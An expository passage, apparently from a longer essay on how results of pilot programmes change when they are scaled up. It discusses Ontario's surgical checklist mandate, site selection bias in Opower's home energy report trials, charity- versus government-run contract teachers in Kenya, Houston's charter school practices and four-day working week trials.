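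Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks, and the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist from July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals during three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The study covers more than 200,000 operations and almost every hospital in the province that performs surgery.

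Deaths within 30 days or in hospital fell from 0.71% to 0.65% (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). Complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. No single hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five such results among 101 hospitals. If only the six had published, their results would have looked like more evidence for the checklist.

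The checklist may still have reduced deaths. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations in the second period. The interval allows for a reduction of up to 20%, but excludes one as large as the 43% found by three earlier studies combined. A small background trend towards safer surgery could also have produced the whole difference.

Ontario's patients were at lower risk than those in the eight-hospital study, and 61% of them did not stay overnight, but this does not explain the checklist's smaller effect in Ontario. Among Ontario's inpatients, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, slightly above the 1.5% in the eight hospitals. It fell to 1.58%, a reduction of about 8%, while deaths in the eight hospitals fell by almost half. For emergency operations in Ontario, the rate fell from 4.51% to 4.12%.

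### Did Ontario test the checklist or the paperwork?

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations between April and June 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Critics found these figures hard to believe, for example in The Hospitalist's news report on the study, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Canadian doctors, one of whom had helped hospitals in every province introduce the checklist, objected to the study's method and conclusions in a reply published by Longwoods, and feared that the study would harm patients. The critics believed that many teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the boxes were supposed to prompt, and that the study was therefore weak evidence of what the checklist does when people actually use it.

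Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory, which is good evidence that official use can exceed real use. Patients with a fully completed checklist had much lower odds of death than patients before the mandate, while the other patients had no reduction. But staff are more likely to skip a checklist when a patient is bleeding and there is no time, so the patients without a completed one were probably in more danger to begin with. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how many lives real use saves.

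Incomplete use also cannot fully explain the contrast. The Patient Safety Solutions newsletter *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that the eight hospitals improved greatly without completing every item either. Poor compliance could explain the contrast only if Ontario's teams used the checklist much less seriously than the original study's teams did.

How much less can be estimated roughly. If the checklist helps only where staff use it properly, then:

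fall in deaths under a mandate = share of operations where the mandate leads to proper use × fall in deaths from proper use

If proper use cuts deaths by 43%, as the earlier studies suggested, Ontario's fall of about 9% would mean that the mandate led to proper use in about 21% of operations. If instead every team used the checklist properly, proper use would cut deaths by about 9%. Both calculations assume that the patients had similar risks and that the checklist caused the whole fall. Death rates alone are consistent with either explanation, so someone would have to watch a sample of operations to find out which is closer to the truth.

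Which calculation is right matters to a surgeon deciding whether to use the checklist, because if it is the first, a team that takes the checklist seriously could prevent many deaths. It matters much less to a health minister considering a mandate like Ontario's, because both calculations predict a fall of about 9%. If such a mandate reliably produces paperwork, the minister should count that as part of the policy's effect, so the critics' reply supports using the checklist but not mandating it.

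Urbach and colleagues also tested whether enthusiastic hospitals did better. They assumed that these hospitals would adopt the checklist earlier, so they compared hospitals that started before April 2010 with those that started later. Early adopters gained no more than late ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that reluctance explains the poor result, because the start date is a crude measure of enthusiasm. Hospitals introduced the checklist in response to the province's reporting plan, so some early adopters may have been quick to comply rather than enthusiastic.

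### Volunteers in South Carolina

A voluntary programme offered South Carolina's hospitals help with introducing the checklist, including training for surgical teams. Haynes and colleagues (2017) compared the 14 hospitals that completed the programme with 44 that did not. Between 2010 and 2013, the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from about 3.4% to 2.8% in the hospitals that completed it and rose from 3.5% to 3.7% in the others. The researchers estimated a relative difference of 22%.

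This comparison handles background trends better than the eight-hospital study could, since a statewide trend would appear in both groups. Death rates in the two groups had also moved in parallel before the programme. But the 14 hospitals selected themselves by finishing the programme, so their selection could depend on what happened after it began. A well-managed hospital is more likely both to complete a long programme and to make surgery safer in other ways during the same years. A hospital that loses its chief surgeon may both drop out and get worse. Parallel trends before the programme cannot rule out this kind of selection. Leuven's comparison of long-stay patients had a similar weakness.

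A fairer test of the offer would count every hospital that received it, whether or not it finished. The 14 hospitals that finished treated about 40% of the state's surgical inpatients. If the programme caused all of their 22% reduction and other hospitals gained nothing, the reduction across the state would be about 9%, the same as the estimate for Ontario. The match is partly luck, since Ontario's figure could easily be zero or twice as large. Still, the two results are closer than they first appear, because South Carolina's 22% covers only hospitals that finished, while Ontario's 9% includes hospitals that would probably have dropped out of a voluntary programme.

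### Who enforces the rule, and what they check

Whether a programme is voluntary or compulsory does not fully explain whether it works. Johns Hopkins used a good deal of compulsion. Doctors had to pass a test before they could insert a catheter, and a nurse could stop them if they broke the rules. Michigan's leaders could also impose sanctions if needed. In both cases the people applying the pressure were close to the work, and at Hopkins they checked the insertion itself.

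Ontario's government checked a percentage that each hospital calculated and reported itself, usually from an operating-room nurse's record of whether the team had completed the checklist. A hospital could report 100% without changing how its teams talked to each other, and its published figure would look the same as that of a hospital that used the checklist very well. An official who can inspect only documents has little power to reward the better hospital. Officials may be in the same position under the laws that now require AI labs to publish safety frameworks.

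The cases suggest that a mandate has more effect where someone at the hospital wants it to work and has the authority to enforce it. None of these studies tested this directly, and hospitals with such people may do better under any policy. A province could test it by making the checklist compulsory everywhere and sending unannounced observers to operations in a random half of its hospitals. If actual use and patient outcomes improved only in that half, the weak point of Ontario's policy would have been how it checked use. If actual use rose but deaths did not fall, the checklist itself would be the more likely problem.

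## Home energy reports: measuring the bias from who goes first

The surgical checklist achieved less in Ontario than in the first eight hospitals. The hospitals were different, and staff may also have used the checklist differently. A researcher who wants to know how much depends on which sites go first needs many sites that try the same practice and measure its results in the same way. Few practices have such a record, but home energy reports, which are letters about household electricity use, do.

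The American company Opower produces these letters for electricity utilities, which send them under their own names. Each Home Energy Report is two pages long and contains a bar chart comparing the household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size, along with tips for using less. The average household on the mailing list gets about seven letters a year.

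A utility can easily withhold the reports from a random set of households, so nearly every Opower programme has run as a randomised trial. Households generally do not know they are in a study, which makes a Hawthorne effect unlikely. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) brought together 111 of these trials, run by 58 utilities and covering 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the United States. The group of households in each trial counts as one site, so a utility that later extended the programme to a second group counts as two sites.

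On average, the letters cut electricity use by 1.31% in the first year. Every site saved electricity, with estimates ranging from 0.50% to 2.63%. Chance error explains only about 13% of the variance between these estimates, so tau is about 0.4 percentage points. Differences of this size can affect whether the programme is worth its cost. If a letter costs $1, the least efficient site paid 14 times as much as the most efficient one for each unit of electricity saved over two years. One early utility ended its programme because it saved too little for the money.

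### Predicting 101 sites from ten

Allcott's test recreates the position of an official who has results from the first ten sites and wants to predict the letters' effect elsewhere. By the usual standards, the official has good evidence, with ten randomised trials in different parts of the country and detailed data on 508,000 households.

Allcott first measured a saving of 1.67% at these ten sites, after a small adjustment for how often each site sent letters. He then checked which of 12 household traits changed the response, and four clearly did. Households that used more electricity than their neighbours saved more. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes, and a swimming pool added about 0.6 points. Each extra 1,000 square feet of floor space added about 0.5 points.

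Next, he used these traits to predict the average saving at the 101 later sites in two ways. First, he started from the ten-site average and added a correction for each trait. Electric heating was more common at the later sites, so the prediction rose to 1.92%. Second, he reweighted the households at the first ten sites to match the later ones, which gave a prediction of 1.66%. He then compared both predictions with the savings measured in the later trials.

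| | First-year saving | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% | |
| Later 101 sites, predicted with corrections | 1.92% | 0.66 too high |
| Later 101 sites, predicted with weights | 1.66% | 0.41 too high |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% | |

The measured figure is slightly above the 1.2% in the World Bank post, which summarised an earlier draft. The letters saved about a quarter less at the later sites than at the first ten. Households served by the country's 882 large utilities spend about $138 billion a year on electricity, so errors of this size would overstate the first-year savings from a national programme by $560 million to $920 million.

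Luck is an unlikely explanation for the first ten sites' larger effects, though a more likely one than Allcott calculates. He finds that chance would produce errors this large less than once in 10,000 times, but his test allows only for chance error within the trials. True effects also differ between sites, so any ten sites could happen to have unusually large ones. The average for ten sites picked at random from the 111 would typically differ from that of the other 101 by about 0.15 percentage points. The actual gap was nearly three times as large, which would happen in roughly one draw in 200.

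### The bias in one line

Site selection bias has a simple formula:

bias = mean effect at the sites that choose to run a trial − mean effect at all sites

To see when it differs from zero, let D be 1 for a site that runs a trial and 0 for one that does not, and let p be the share of sites that run one. Averaged over all sites, the effect multiplied by D equals p times the mean effect at the trial sites. Subtracting p times the mean effect at all sites gives the covariance between the effect and D. The covariance is therefore p times the bias, and so:

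bias = covariance(effect, D) / p = r × tau × √((1 − p) / p)

Here r is the correlation between a site's effect and its choice to run a trial. The last step uses D's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). The bias is zero if the choice is unrelated to the effect, or if the effect is the same everywhere. According to another World Bank post, *External Validity in Policy Evaluations that Choose Sites Purposively* (Olsen, Orr and colleagues, 2013) also models the bias as a product of three factors.

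Suppose the letters would save 2.0% at utility A, 1.6% at B, 1.2% at C, 0.8% at D and 0.4% at E, an average of 1.2%. Two of these utilities run trials, each large enough to measure the local effect perfectly.

| Utilities that run trials | Average saving in the trials | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.6% | +0.4 |
| A and E | 1.2% | 0 |
| C and E | 0.8% | −0.4 |

If A and C go first, the effect multiplied by D averages (2.0 + 1.2) / 5 = 0.64 across the five utilities. Subtracting p times the average effect, 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, leaves a covariance of 0.16, and dividing that by p gives a bias of 0.4 points. If A and E go first, their average is correct, although each trial alone would be off by 0.8 points. When A and C go first, the error is larger for predictions about only the three utilities that have not yet tried the letters. They would save 0.93% on average, 0.67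 points below the trial result.

Allcott compares the first ten sites with the other 101, so his comparison is of this second kind. The early average was about 0.36 points higher than the average for all 111 sites. With p at 10/111 and tau at about 0.4, the formula gives a correlation of only about 0.3. Because so few sites went first, a fairly weak tendency for responsive sites to go early made the early results more than a quarter too high.

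### Why the responsive sites went first

Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to join, and to join early, and their customers saved more once the letters arrived. Allcott measured these local preferences with an index of income, education, hybrid car ownership, voting, state energy-saving rules and customers' use of renewable power schemes. Of the utilities that had joined by February 2013, 97% were in states that required utilities to save energy, compared with 55% of the utilities that had not joined.

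Ownership mattered too. For-profit utilities have little reason to help customers buy less electricity unless a state makes them, and most held back at first. More joined after the early trials succeeded and states tightened their rules. Among utilities that were similar on the other traits Allcott measured, the letters saved about half a percentage point less at for-profit utilities than at cooperatives and other non-profits. He suggests that customers of for-profit utilities may trust the information less, but the trials did not test this.

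Neither pattern seems to have been deliberate, since nobody knew then where the letters would work best. Opower's co-founder Alex Laskey told Allcott that the founders began with people they knew, then cold-called other utilities, and spoke to between 50 and 100 before signing up ten.

Many utilities deliberately began with heavy users, who have more electricity use to cut, and extended the programme if it worked. Each new group at the same utility saved about 0.09 percentage points less than the one before. Differences in electricity use account for about a third of that decline, and for nearly all of it when savings are measured in kilowatt-hours. Starting with heavy users was sensible because the first letters went where they would save the most, but it made the first result a poor forecast of what other households would save.

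Households everywhere may have responded less after 2010, for example because the recession had already led them to cut their bills, and this could look much like a change in who joined. Allcott found that accounting for changes in local wages and electricity use made almost no difference to the decline. Utilities also sent letters about as often as before, and Opower's managers thought the letters had improved. These checks make a general decline in responsiveness less likely but don't rule it out.

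The researchers whose work inspired the programme hung cards comparing energy use between neighbours on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. The savings were three to six times those at Opower's first ten sites. Allcott considers this consistent with site selection bias. But the researchers delivered the cards by hand, and small studies often exaggerate effects, so the suburb may explain only part of the difference.

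### Why adjusting for household traits did not remove the bias

Adjusting for known household differences did not improve the prediction, although an analyst would normally expect it to. One method left the prediction almost unchanged, and the other raised it from 1.67% to 1.92%, further from the true figure of 1.26%. The correction for electric heating may have been right, because the later sites did have more electrically heated homes, which save more. But those sites must also have differed in ways that lowered savings and that the household data did not capture, so correcting only for the favourable differences increased the error. If the corrections for measured traits were accurate, the unmeasured differences reduced savings by about 0.66 percentage points.

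Some of the missing differences were traits of the utility, such as its ownership. All customers of a cooperative share the same supplier, just as the insurance firm's 60 teams shared the same managers, so reweighting those customers cannot show how customers of a for-profit company would respond. The data cover half a million households, but only ten utilities can be compared to learn how ownership matters.

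Adjusting for a trait can make a prediction worse even when the trait varies between households. Within the first ten sites, neighbourhoods with more Democratic voters saved less. These neighbourhoods tended to have lower incomes, more renters and lower electricity use, and the link with voting largely disappeared once Allcott controlled for past use. Across utilities, however, savings were larger in more Democratic areas. An analyst who applied the neighbourhood pattern to a new utility in a Democratic area would have adjusted the prediction in the wrong direction. Allcott therefore left voting out of his main household-level prediction.

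The adjusted predictions also didn't help rank the 101 later sites, where predicted and actual savings were uncorrelated. Among the first ten sites, Allcott predicted each site's savings from the other nine. The typical error was 0.41 percentage points with a simple average, and correcting for household traits raised it to 0.58.

Data on the utilities themselves explain more of the decline from earlier to later sites. But even with 111 trials, traits such as ownership, size and local preferences account for just under a third of it.

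Allcott used the first ten sites to test two methods that are cheaper than randomised trials and could be used at more sites. A before-and-after comparison, like the one in Michigan's hospitals but adjusted for weather, put the saving at 2.92%, while the randomised trials had found 1.67%. Comparing the change with electricity use at other utilities in the same state only lowered the estimate to 2.88%. Both errors are about two to three times as large as the errors in predicting the later sites.

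This ranking may not hold for every practice. Ahlin, an economist at Michigan State University, uses a theoretical model to show that trials can be more biased than observational studies when the practice is risky and each site decides whether to take part. Sites that expect harm would refuse to join, however many other sites repeated the trial. Opower is a poor test of that argument because a letter about electricity use carries little risk for a utility.

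### What identical letters cannot test

The World Bank post that discusses Olsen and colleagues divides the gap between a trial and wider use into differences in population and differences in implementation. Opower's trials mostly measure the population differences. One company wrote almost the same letter for every site, so fidelity was high and the implementer hardly changed. Utility staff did not have to change how they worked, whereas a surgical checklist needs a whole team to stop and talk. When a practice depends on staff in this way, implementation differs as well as population, so the total gap could be much larger than Opower's, although the two kinds of difference can also offset each other.

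The later sites also volunteered, though state rules had pushed some of them to act. At the time of the study, 824 of the 882 large utilities had not joined. Allcott used the traits of all 882 to estimate that a national programme would save $1.45 billion in its first year, or about 1.05% of electricity spending. Applying the average of the 111 trials to the whole country would give $1.80 billion. If the lower estimate is right, the first ten sites overstated the national effect by almost 60%. But the lower estimate assumes that no unmeasured trait affected both who joined and how much they saved, and the unexplained decline among the 111 sites is a reason to doubt that.

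A stronger test would include sites that never volunteered. *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively* (Bell, Orr and colleagues, 2012) describes such a test for schools. It starts with the effect of Reading First, a reading programme, in every school district in 15 American states. For each of 12 other education studies, it then recalculates that effect using only the districts that took part in the study. Each difference from the full result is the error that would have come from testing Reading First in those districts alone.

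### When early sites understate the effect

Early sites can understate the effect if they are already well run and have less to gain, like the keen firm that has already adopted other good practices. For example, Allcott compared 1,903 small-loan providers worldwide and found that the 35 that had worked with researchers on randomised trials made smaller loans on average, which suggests that fewer of their borrowers default. A new repayment scheme might therefore prevent more defaults at the providers that had never run a trial.

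Good management has the opposite effect if the practice requires skill. In the 1990s, two large trials tested surgery to clear the main artery in the neck, and accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials found the operation fairly effective, its use nearly doubled. Researchers later found that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether a new practice replaces what good organisations already do or relies on it.

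The utilities that joined Opower's program differed from the others in ways that could bias the trial results in either direction. Their customers used about a fifth less electricity, so the same percentage saving meant fewer kilowatt-hours. For-profit utilities, where the letters worked less well, made up 74% of those that had joined by 2013 but only 15% of the rest. On its own, this difference would make the 111 trials understate the national effect. Utilities that already spent more on saving energy could have had less left to gain, but Allcott found no clear link between that spending and the letters' effect.

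Sites can also be chosen for reasons that have little to do with how well a programme would work there. *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations* examines where the British government ran pilots of employment and welfare programmes in England. Districts with more clients were more likely to host a pilot, but the study rejects the idea that officials favoured districts where the programmes would work better. It defines such districts narrowly and does not examine whether keen local managers or members of parliament influenced the choice.

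## Contract teachers in Kenya: the same programme run by a charity and by the government

An experiment in Kenya tested what happens when a different organisation takes over a programme, which Opower's trials cannot show. Researchers randomly chose which schools would get an extra teacher through a charity and which through the government.

### The first trial, in western Kenya

Kenya abolished primary school fees in 2003. Enrolment rose by nearly 30%, and parents' committees lost the money many of them had used to hire extra teachers. The government had also stopped recruiting permanent teachers, so trained teachers were looking for work while first-grade classes in western Kenya averaged 83 pupils.

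*School governance, teacher incentives, and pupil–teacher ratios* (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2015) reports a test of a cheap remedy in 2005 and 2006. The charity International Child Support gave 70 randomly chosen schools money to hire one more trained teacher each, on a one-year contract at about a quarter of a permanent teacher's salary. A school committee made up mostly of parents chose the teacher and could decline to renew the contract. Another 70 schools served as the comparison group. In the schools with an extra teacher, the charity's staff randomly assigned pupils either to that teacher or to the permanent ones.

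Under the basic programme, the contract teachers' pupils scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than pupils in the comparison schools (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.45). A gain of that size would put an average pupil ahead of about 59% of the comparison group. Pupils who stayed with permanent teachers gained only 0.04 standard deviations, although their classes had also shrunk by about half. A year after the programme ended, the gains had mostly faded.

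The difference probably came from effort. On unannounced visits, observers found about 70% of contract teachers in a classroom teaching, against 58% of permanent teachers in the comparison schools. In the schools that had received an extra teacher, only 42% of permanent teachers were teaching, because they used the extra help to work less. Contract teachers had reason to work hard, since the committee could replace them and a good record could help them get a permanent post. About half eventually got one, and those whose pupils did well were more likely to.

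### One programme, two managers

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would fund contract teachers across the country. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports on the pilot. The researchers selected 192 government primary schools with crowded classes, in all eight provinces, and sorted them into 64 groups of three similar schools. In each group, they randomly assigned one school to get a contract teacher through the charity World Vision Kenya, one to get a contract teacher through the Ministry of Education, and one to get none.

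Both programmes used the same contracts, required qualifications and instructions to schools. Teachers started in June 2010, and one team of examiners tested pupils in all three arms in October 2011. The table gives the gain over schools without an extra teacher, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjustment for earlier scores | Charity | Government | Gap |
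|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 (−0.06 to 0.37) | 0.12 (−0.08 to 0.33) | 0.03 (−0.20 to 0.26) |
| School's average score before the trial | 0.18 (0.01 to 0.36) | 0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) | 0.16 (−0.02 to 0.35) |
| Change within each school | 0.18 (0.00 to 0.35) | −0.02 (−0.21 to 0.16) | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.38) |

Bold and colleagues prefer the estimates adjusted for test scores before the trial, and conclude that the government's teachers had no effect. Without the adjustment, the gap between the charity's results and the government's nearly disappears. Schools in the government arm happened to start with higher scores, so finishing level with the charity's schools meant that they had improved less. Adjusting is right if that early lead was real, but it would create a false gap if the lead came from errors in the first round of tests.

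The researchers looked for such errors. Eight of the 91 test questions functioned differently in the two arms, and chance alone would produce about five. The draw, made with coloured balls from bags, also looks sound. The adjustment is therefore reasonable and the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The interval for the government's result includes 0.18, the charity's result.

A different charity from the one in the first trial got a similar gain in schools across the whole country, some of them in remote areas, which suggests that the first trial's findings hold in other places. Moving the programme to new provinces reduced the gain much less than handing it to the government.

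### Late pay, monitoring and hiring

The government followed the plan about as closely as the charity did, at least on points an inspector could easily check. Nearly the same share of schools hired a teacher under each, and almost all placed the teacher in the intended grade. As with hospital checklists, nobody could have told from such records that the results differed. Other parts of management differed more.

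| | Charity | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Schools that hired a teacher at some point | 86% | 88% |
| Months with a teacher in post, out of 17 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Average delay in pay | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| Schools that received a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |
| Teachers present when observers came | 73% | 63% |
| Teachers who were friends or relatives of staff or committee members | 37% | 67% |

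Late pay has the clearest link to test scores. Each extra month of delay was associated with about 0.06 standard deviations less improvement, so the 0.9-month difference in delay could account for roughly a third of the 0.16 gap. This is only a correlation, and an education office that pays late may neglect its schools in other ways.

Empty posts explain less of the gap. If the charity's gain of 0.18 were proportional to the months with a teacher in post, having a teacher for 11.6 months instead of 13.0 would reduce the gain to 0.16. Monitoring may have mattered, but the link between visits and test scores is estimated too imprecisely to tell, and the difference in attendance could be due to chance.

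There is little sign that the ministry hired worse teachers than the charity did. Its recruits had slightly more education. In the first trial, about a third of the contract teachers were relatives of permanent teachers, and their pupils seemed to learn less, but in the second trial, schools that hired friends or relatives improved as much as others. The government's recruits may simply have lived nearer to the school and known more people there.

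### The union's response to 18,000 new teachers

Under political pressure, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers in October 2010, four months after the pilot's teachers started and before it had the pilot's results. This was nearly one teacher for every primary school in the country. The national teachers' union wanted the new teachers to have permanent jobs and union wages, so it sued and organised protests that ended in a national strike. In September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent.

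The agreement did not cover the teachers in the pilot, but those in the government arm may have expected to benefit from it. A teacher who expects a permanent job regardless of performance has less reason to work hard. In the government arm, 38% of contract teachers said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% in the charity arm. The two groups were later about equally likely to have permanent posts (42% and 47%), so any effect on effort must have come from what teachers believed during the trial.

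Better evidence comes from schools where one of the 18,000 worked alongside the pilot's teacher. In the government arm, these schools gained 0.26 standard deviations less than the other schools. In the charity arm there was almost no difference. If the gap arose only because the ministry sent its new teachers to schools where pupils were progressing slowly, the charity's teachers there should have done worse too. Contact with the union shows the same pattern, with a difference of 0.29 in the government arm and almost none in the charity arm. That comparison is weaker because the contact may be a result of bad management, since a teacher whose salary is three months late has a good reason to contact a union. Both differences are uncertain enough that they could be zero.

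Resentment is another possible explanation, which Bold and colleagues credit to a referee. Contract teachers may have found their low pay more unfair when they worked for the government, which was paying the permanent teacher next door much more. The trial cannot separate resentment from false hopes of a permanent job.

### Was it the government or the scale?

The researchers treat late pay and weak monitoring as problems of working with the Kenyan government at any scale, and the union's campaign as a result of going national. Where the pilot's teachers had no contact with the union or with the 18,000 teachers hired nationally, the gap between charity and government was about 0.07 instead of 0.16. The researchers therefore attribute roughly half of the gap to the political reaction. The estimate is rough because it rests on about a hundred observations and on non-randomised differences in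 exposure. The remaining 0.07 could easily be zero or as large as 0.3.

The two trials together cover three of the four combinations that would be needed to separate the manager from the scale:

| | No national programme | National programme under way |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Scores rose (first trial) | Scores rose by 0.18 |
| Government | Not tested | Scores rose by 0.02 |

Random assignment supports the comparison within the right-hand column, which shows that the manager made a difference while the national programme was under way. That comparison does not show how the government would have done without the programme. The government's failure depended entirely on scale if its teachers would then have raised scores by 0.18, and not at all if they would still have raised them by only 0.02. Finding out would take a government-run pilot that nobody expected to lead to a national programme.

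The charity's teachers did well during the same strike, so scale alone was probably not the problem. The most plausible explanation combines scale with government employment. A union has little reason to fight over 70 teachers employed through a charity, but 18,000 low-paid teachers on the government payroll threaten its members' wages. This is an industry-wide political effect, and a government pilot that ended before the national programme began would have missed it.

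The dispute also changed the programme. According to Duflo and colleagues, the government hired the 18,000 teachers at much higher salaries than in the first trial, gave great weight to applicants' graduation year, and promised the teachers permanent posts. School committees thus lost most of their influence over hiring, and teachers lost much of their incentive to perform well. The pilot did not measure how the 18,000 teachers affected their pupils.

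### When governments do succeed

The Kenyan result does not show that governments cannot run such programmes. Within each arm, Bold and colleagues also randomly varied the teachers' pay, who hired them, and whether the school committee was trained to supervise them. In the government arm, scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations in schools that combined committee training, higher pay and central hiring. With the same pay and hiring but no training, scores fell by 0.25, though that fall could be due to chance. The national programme most resembled the version without training. But each version had only four schools, and the best of the government arm's eight combinations will usually look good partly by luck.

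In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, contract teachers raised scores by about 0.15 standard deviations in a large trial that let schools use them as they saw fit. Bold and colleagues consider those conditions closer to their government arm than to their charity arm. They also cite Kenya's national deworming campaign as a government success. Unlike a contract teacher's effort, the effect of a deworming tablet doesn't depend on what the person providing it believes about their contract.

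*Injecting Charter School Best Practices into Traditional Public Schools* (Fryer, 2014) reports a trial of a more demanding set of practices in Houston, Texas. Charter schools are publicly funded but independently run, and some get very good results with disadvantaged children. The trial introduced five of their practices in 20 of the city's lowest-performing public schools: more teaching time, better staff, intensive tutoring, frequent use of test data, and high expectations. The main randomised comparison covers 16 elementary schools, eight with the new practices and eight without.

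Maths scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations a year in the elementary schools and by 0.15 in the secondary schools, which Fryer could not assign at random. Reading scores hardly changed. Ranked with 27 charter elementary schools in New York, Houston's would have come third in maths and twelfth in reading, though the comparison is rough because the two cities' pupils and tests differ. Still, the practices seem to have kept much of their effect on maths when a large public school system used them.

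Houston changed the staff of its schools much more than the Kenyan ministry did. The district replaced 19 of the 20 head teachers, and Fryer and the district's superintendent interviewed the candidates themselves. Forty-six percent of the teachers left or lost their posts, and buying out their contracts cost the district over $5 million. Teachers in these schools then received about ten times as many classroom observations with feedback as teachers elsewhere in the district. The Kenyan ministry, by contrast, added one teacher to each school and relied on the same district offices to pay and monitor them.

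Fryer estimates that replacing weaker teachers with average ones would raise elementary maths scores by at most 0.07, so the new staff can explain only a little over a third of the improvement. Tutoring probably explains part of the rest. Fourth-grade pupils who were behind had daily maths tutoring in groups of three, and scores in that grade rose by 0.33 a year.

Houston is therefore good evidence that a public body can make such practices work, but weak evidence about ordinary staff or reluctant organisations. Education Next's *Are Charter Schools Models of Reform for Traditional Public Schools?* first reported that Fryer had convinced the district to take part, then corrected this to say that district officials had been eager to do so. Eleven of the 20 schools were also officially failing or close to it, which made drastic changes easier to impose. Fryer found similar maths gains in Denver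 and Chicago, though without random assignment. Houston did not test whether the tutoring and longer hours would work in a school district that kept its managers and staff.

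## The four-day week: trials among firms that wanted it to work

In trials of the four-day week, employees report most of the outcomes themselves, whereas the contract teachers in Kenya did not mark their own pupils' tests. Employees also usually keep the free day only if their employer judges the trial a success, and the employers have chosen to take part.

### Eight weeks at Perpetual Guardian

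Perpetual Guardian, a New Zealand company that manages trusts and wills, tried a four-day week in March and April 2018. It gave its roughly 240 staff one day off a week at full pay, according to *Four-day work week gets the tick* (2018), an article from Auckland University of Technology.

*The promise of a four-day week?* (Delaney and Casey, 2021) describes the trial from the employees' side. It does not name the firm, but the details match Perpetual Guardian, which had invited Delaney and one other academic to study its trial. The founder announced that the free day would probably become permanent if productivity held up. Each team chose its own productivity measures and reported on them. The company also hired a public relations firm, and several employees felt they had to make the trial work because the country was watching.

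The other academic was Jarrod Haar, a professor of human resource management. His *Overview of the Perpetual Guardian 4-day (paid 5) Work Trial* (2018) reports surveys from the week before the trial and the week after, with no comparison group. Among the 122 employees he could match across both surveys, average job stress fell from 45% to 38%. Supervisors rated their teams' job performance at 4.91 out of 6 before the trial and 4.93 after, which suggests people did the same work in less time.

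Haar also compared his results with a staff survey that the company had run in November 2017, before it announced the trial. The scores below are averages out of 5.

| | November 2017 | Just before the trial | Just after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-life balance | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Commitment to the company | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Fairness of rewards | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

On all seven measures Haar compared, at least two thirds of the improvement came before anyone had taken one of the extra days off. He thinks the announcement had already raised people's opinion of the company, and concludes that the trial's true benefit is probably larger than his before-and-after figures suggest. But staff did not yet have more time at home, so much of the early rise must reflect hope, gratitude or the planning that teams did beforehand. Hope and gratitude may also have raised the scores after the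 trial.

News reports left out the work-life balance score from just before the trial. HRM Online's *Does a four-day working week really work?* gives a rise from 54% to 78%, while AUT's *Working 4-day weeks for 5 days' pay?* (2018) reports that 78% of employees said they could manage the balance better. The 78% is probably an average score and not a share of the staff, because average scores of 2.7 and 3.9 out of 5 are exactly 54% and 78%. On the same conversion, the omitted score was 70%.

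Most of the 45 employees Delaney and Casey heard from wanted to keep the four-day week. They had cut down on chat and tea breaks to get their work done, and some found the pace stressful and were glad to return to five days. One senior leader thought the quality of some work had fallen. The permanent policy differed from the trial in that employees had to apply for the free day and stay available for work on it, and managers could withdraw it if productivity dropped.

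### From one firm to 141

Perpetual Guardian's founder, Andrew Barnes, later founded 4 Day Week Global, which promotes the four-day week and coordinates trials. Its first trials included almost 100 companies across six English-speaking countries, according to Veal (2023), *Four-day work week trials have been labeled a 'resounding success'*.

The largest analysis of these trials, *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), covers 2,896 employees at 141 organisations. Each firm first spent about eight weeks reorganising its work, for example by dropping unnecessary meetings (Scientific American, *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*). Employees answered questions about their well-being before the change and again after six months.

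The first version of the study had no comparison group, and the journal rejected it. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies, shows that the researchers then added 285 employees at 12 American firms. These firms had attended an information session about the trials but had not joined. Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* (2026), a review of the study by a company that sells scheduling software, gives these averages:

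| | Trial firms, before | Trial firms, after | Comparison firms, before | Comparison firms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.38 | 2.90 | 2.94 |
| Job satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.07 | 7.59 | 6.66 | 6.47 |
| Mental health (1 to 5) | 2.93 | 3.32 | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| Physical health (1 to 5) | 3.01 | 3.29 | 3.06 | 3.09 |
| Weekly hours, firm average | 39.2 | 34.0 | 38.9 | 39.2 |

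The trial firms improved on every measure, while the comparison firms hardly changed. That makes a background trend an unlikely explanation, although the comparison group is small and was surveyed later than most of the trial firms. About 58% of employees in the trial firms answered both surveys, compared with about 34% in the comparison firms. If people who disliked the new schedule were less likely to answer the second survey, the results overstate the improvement.

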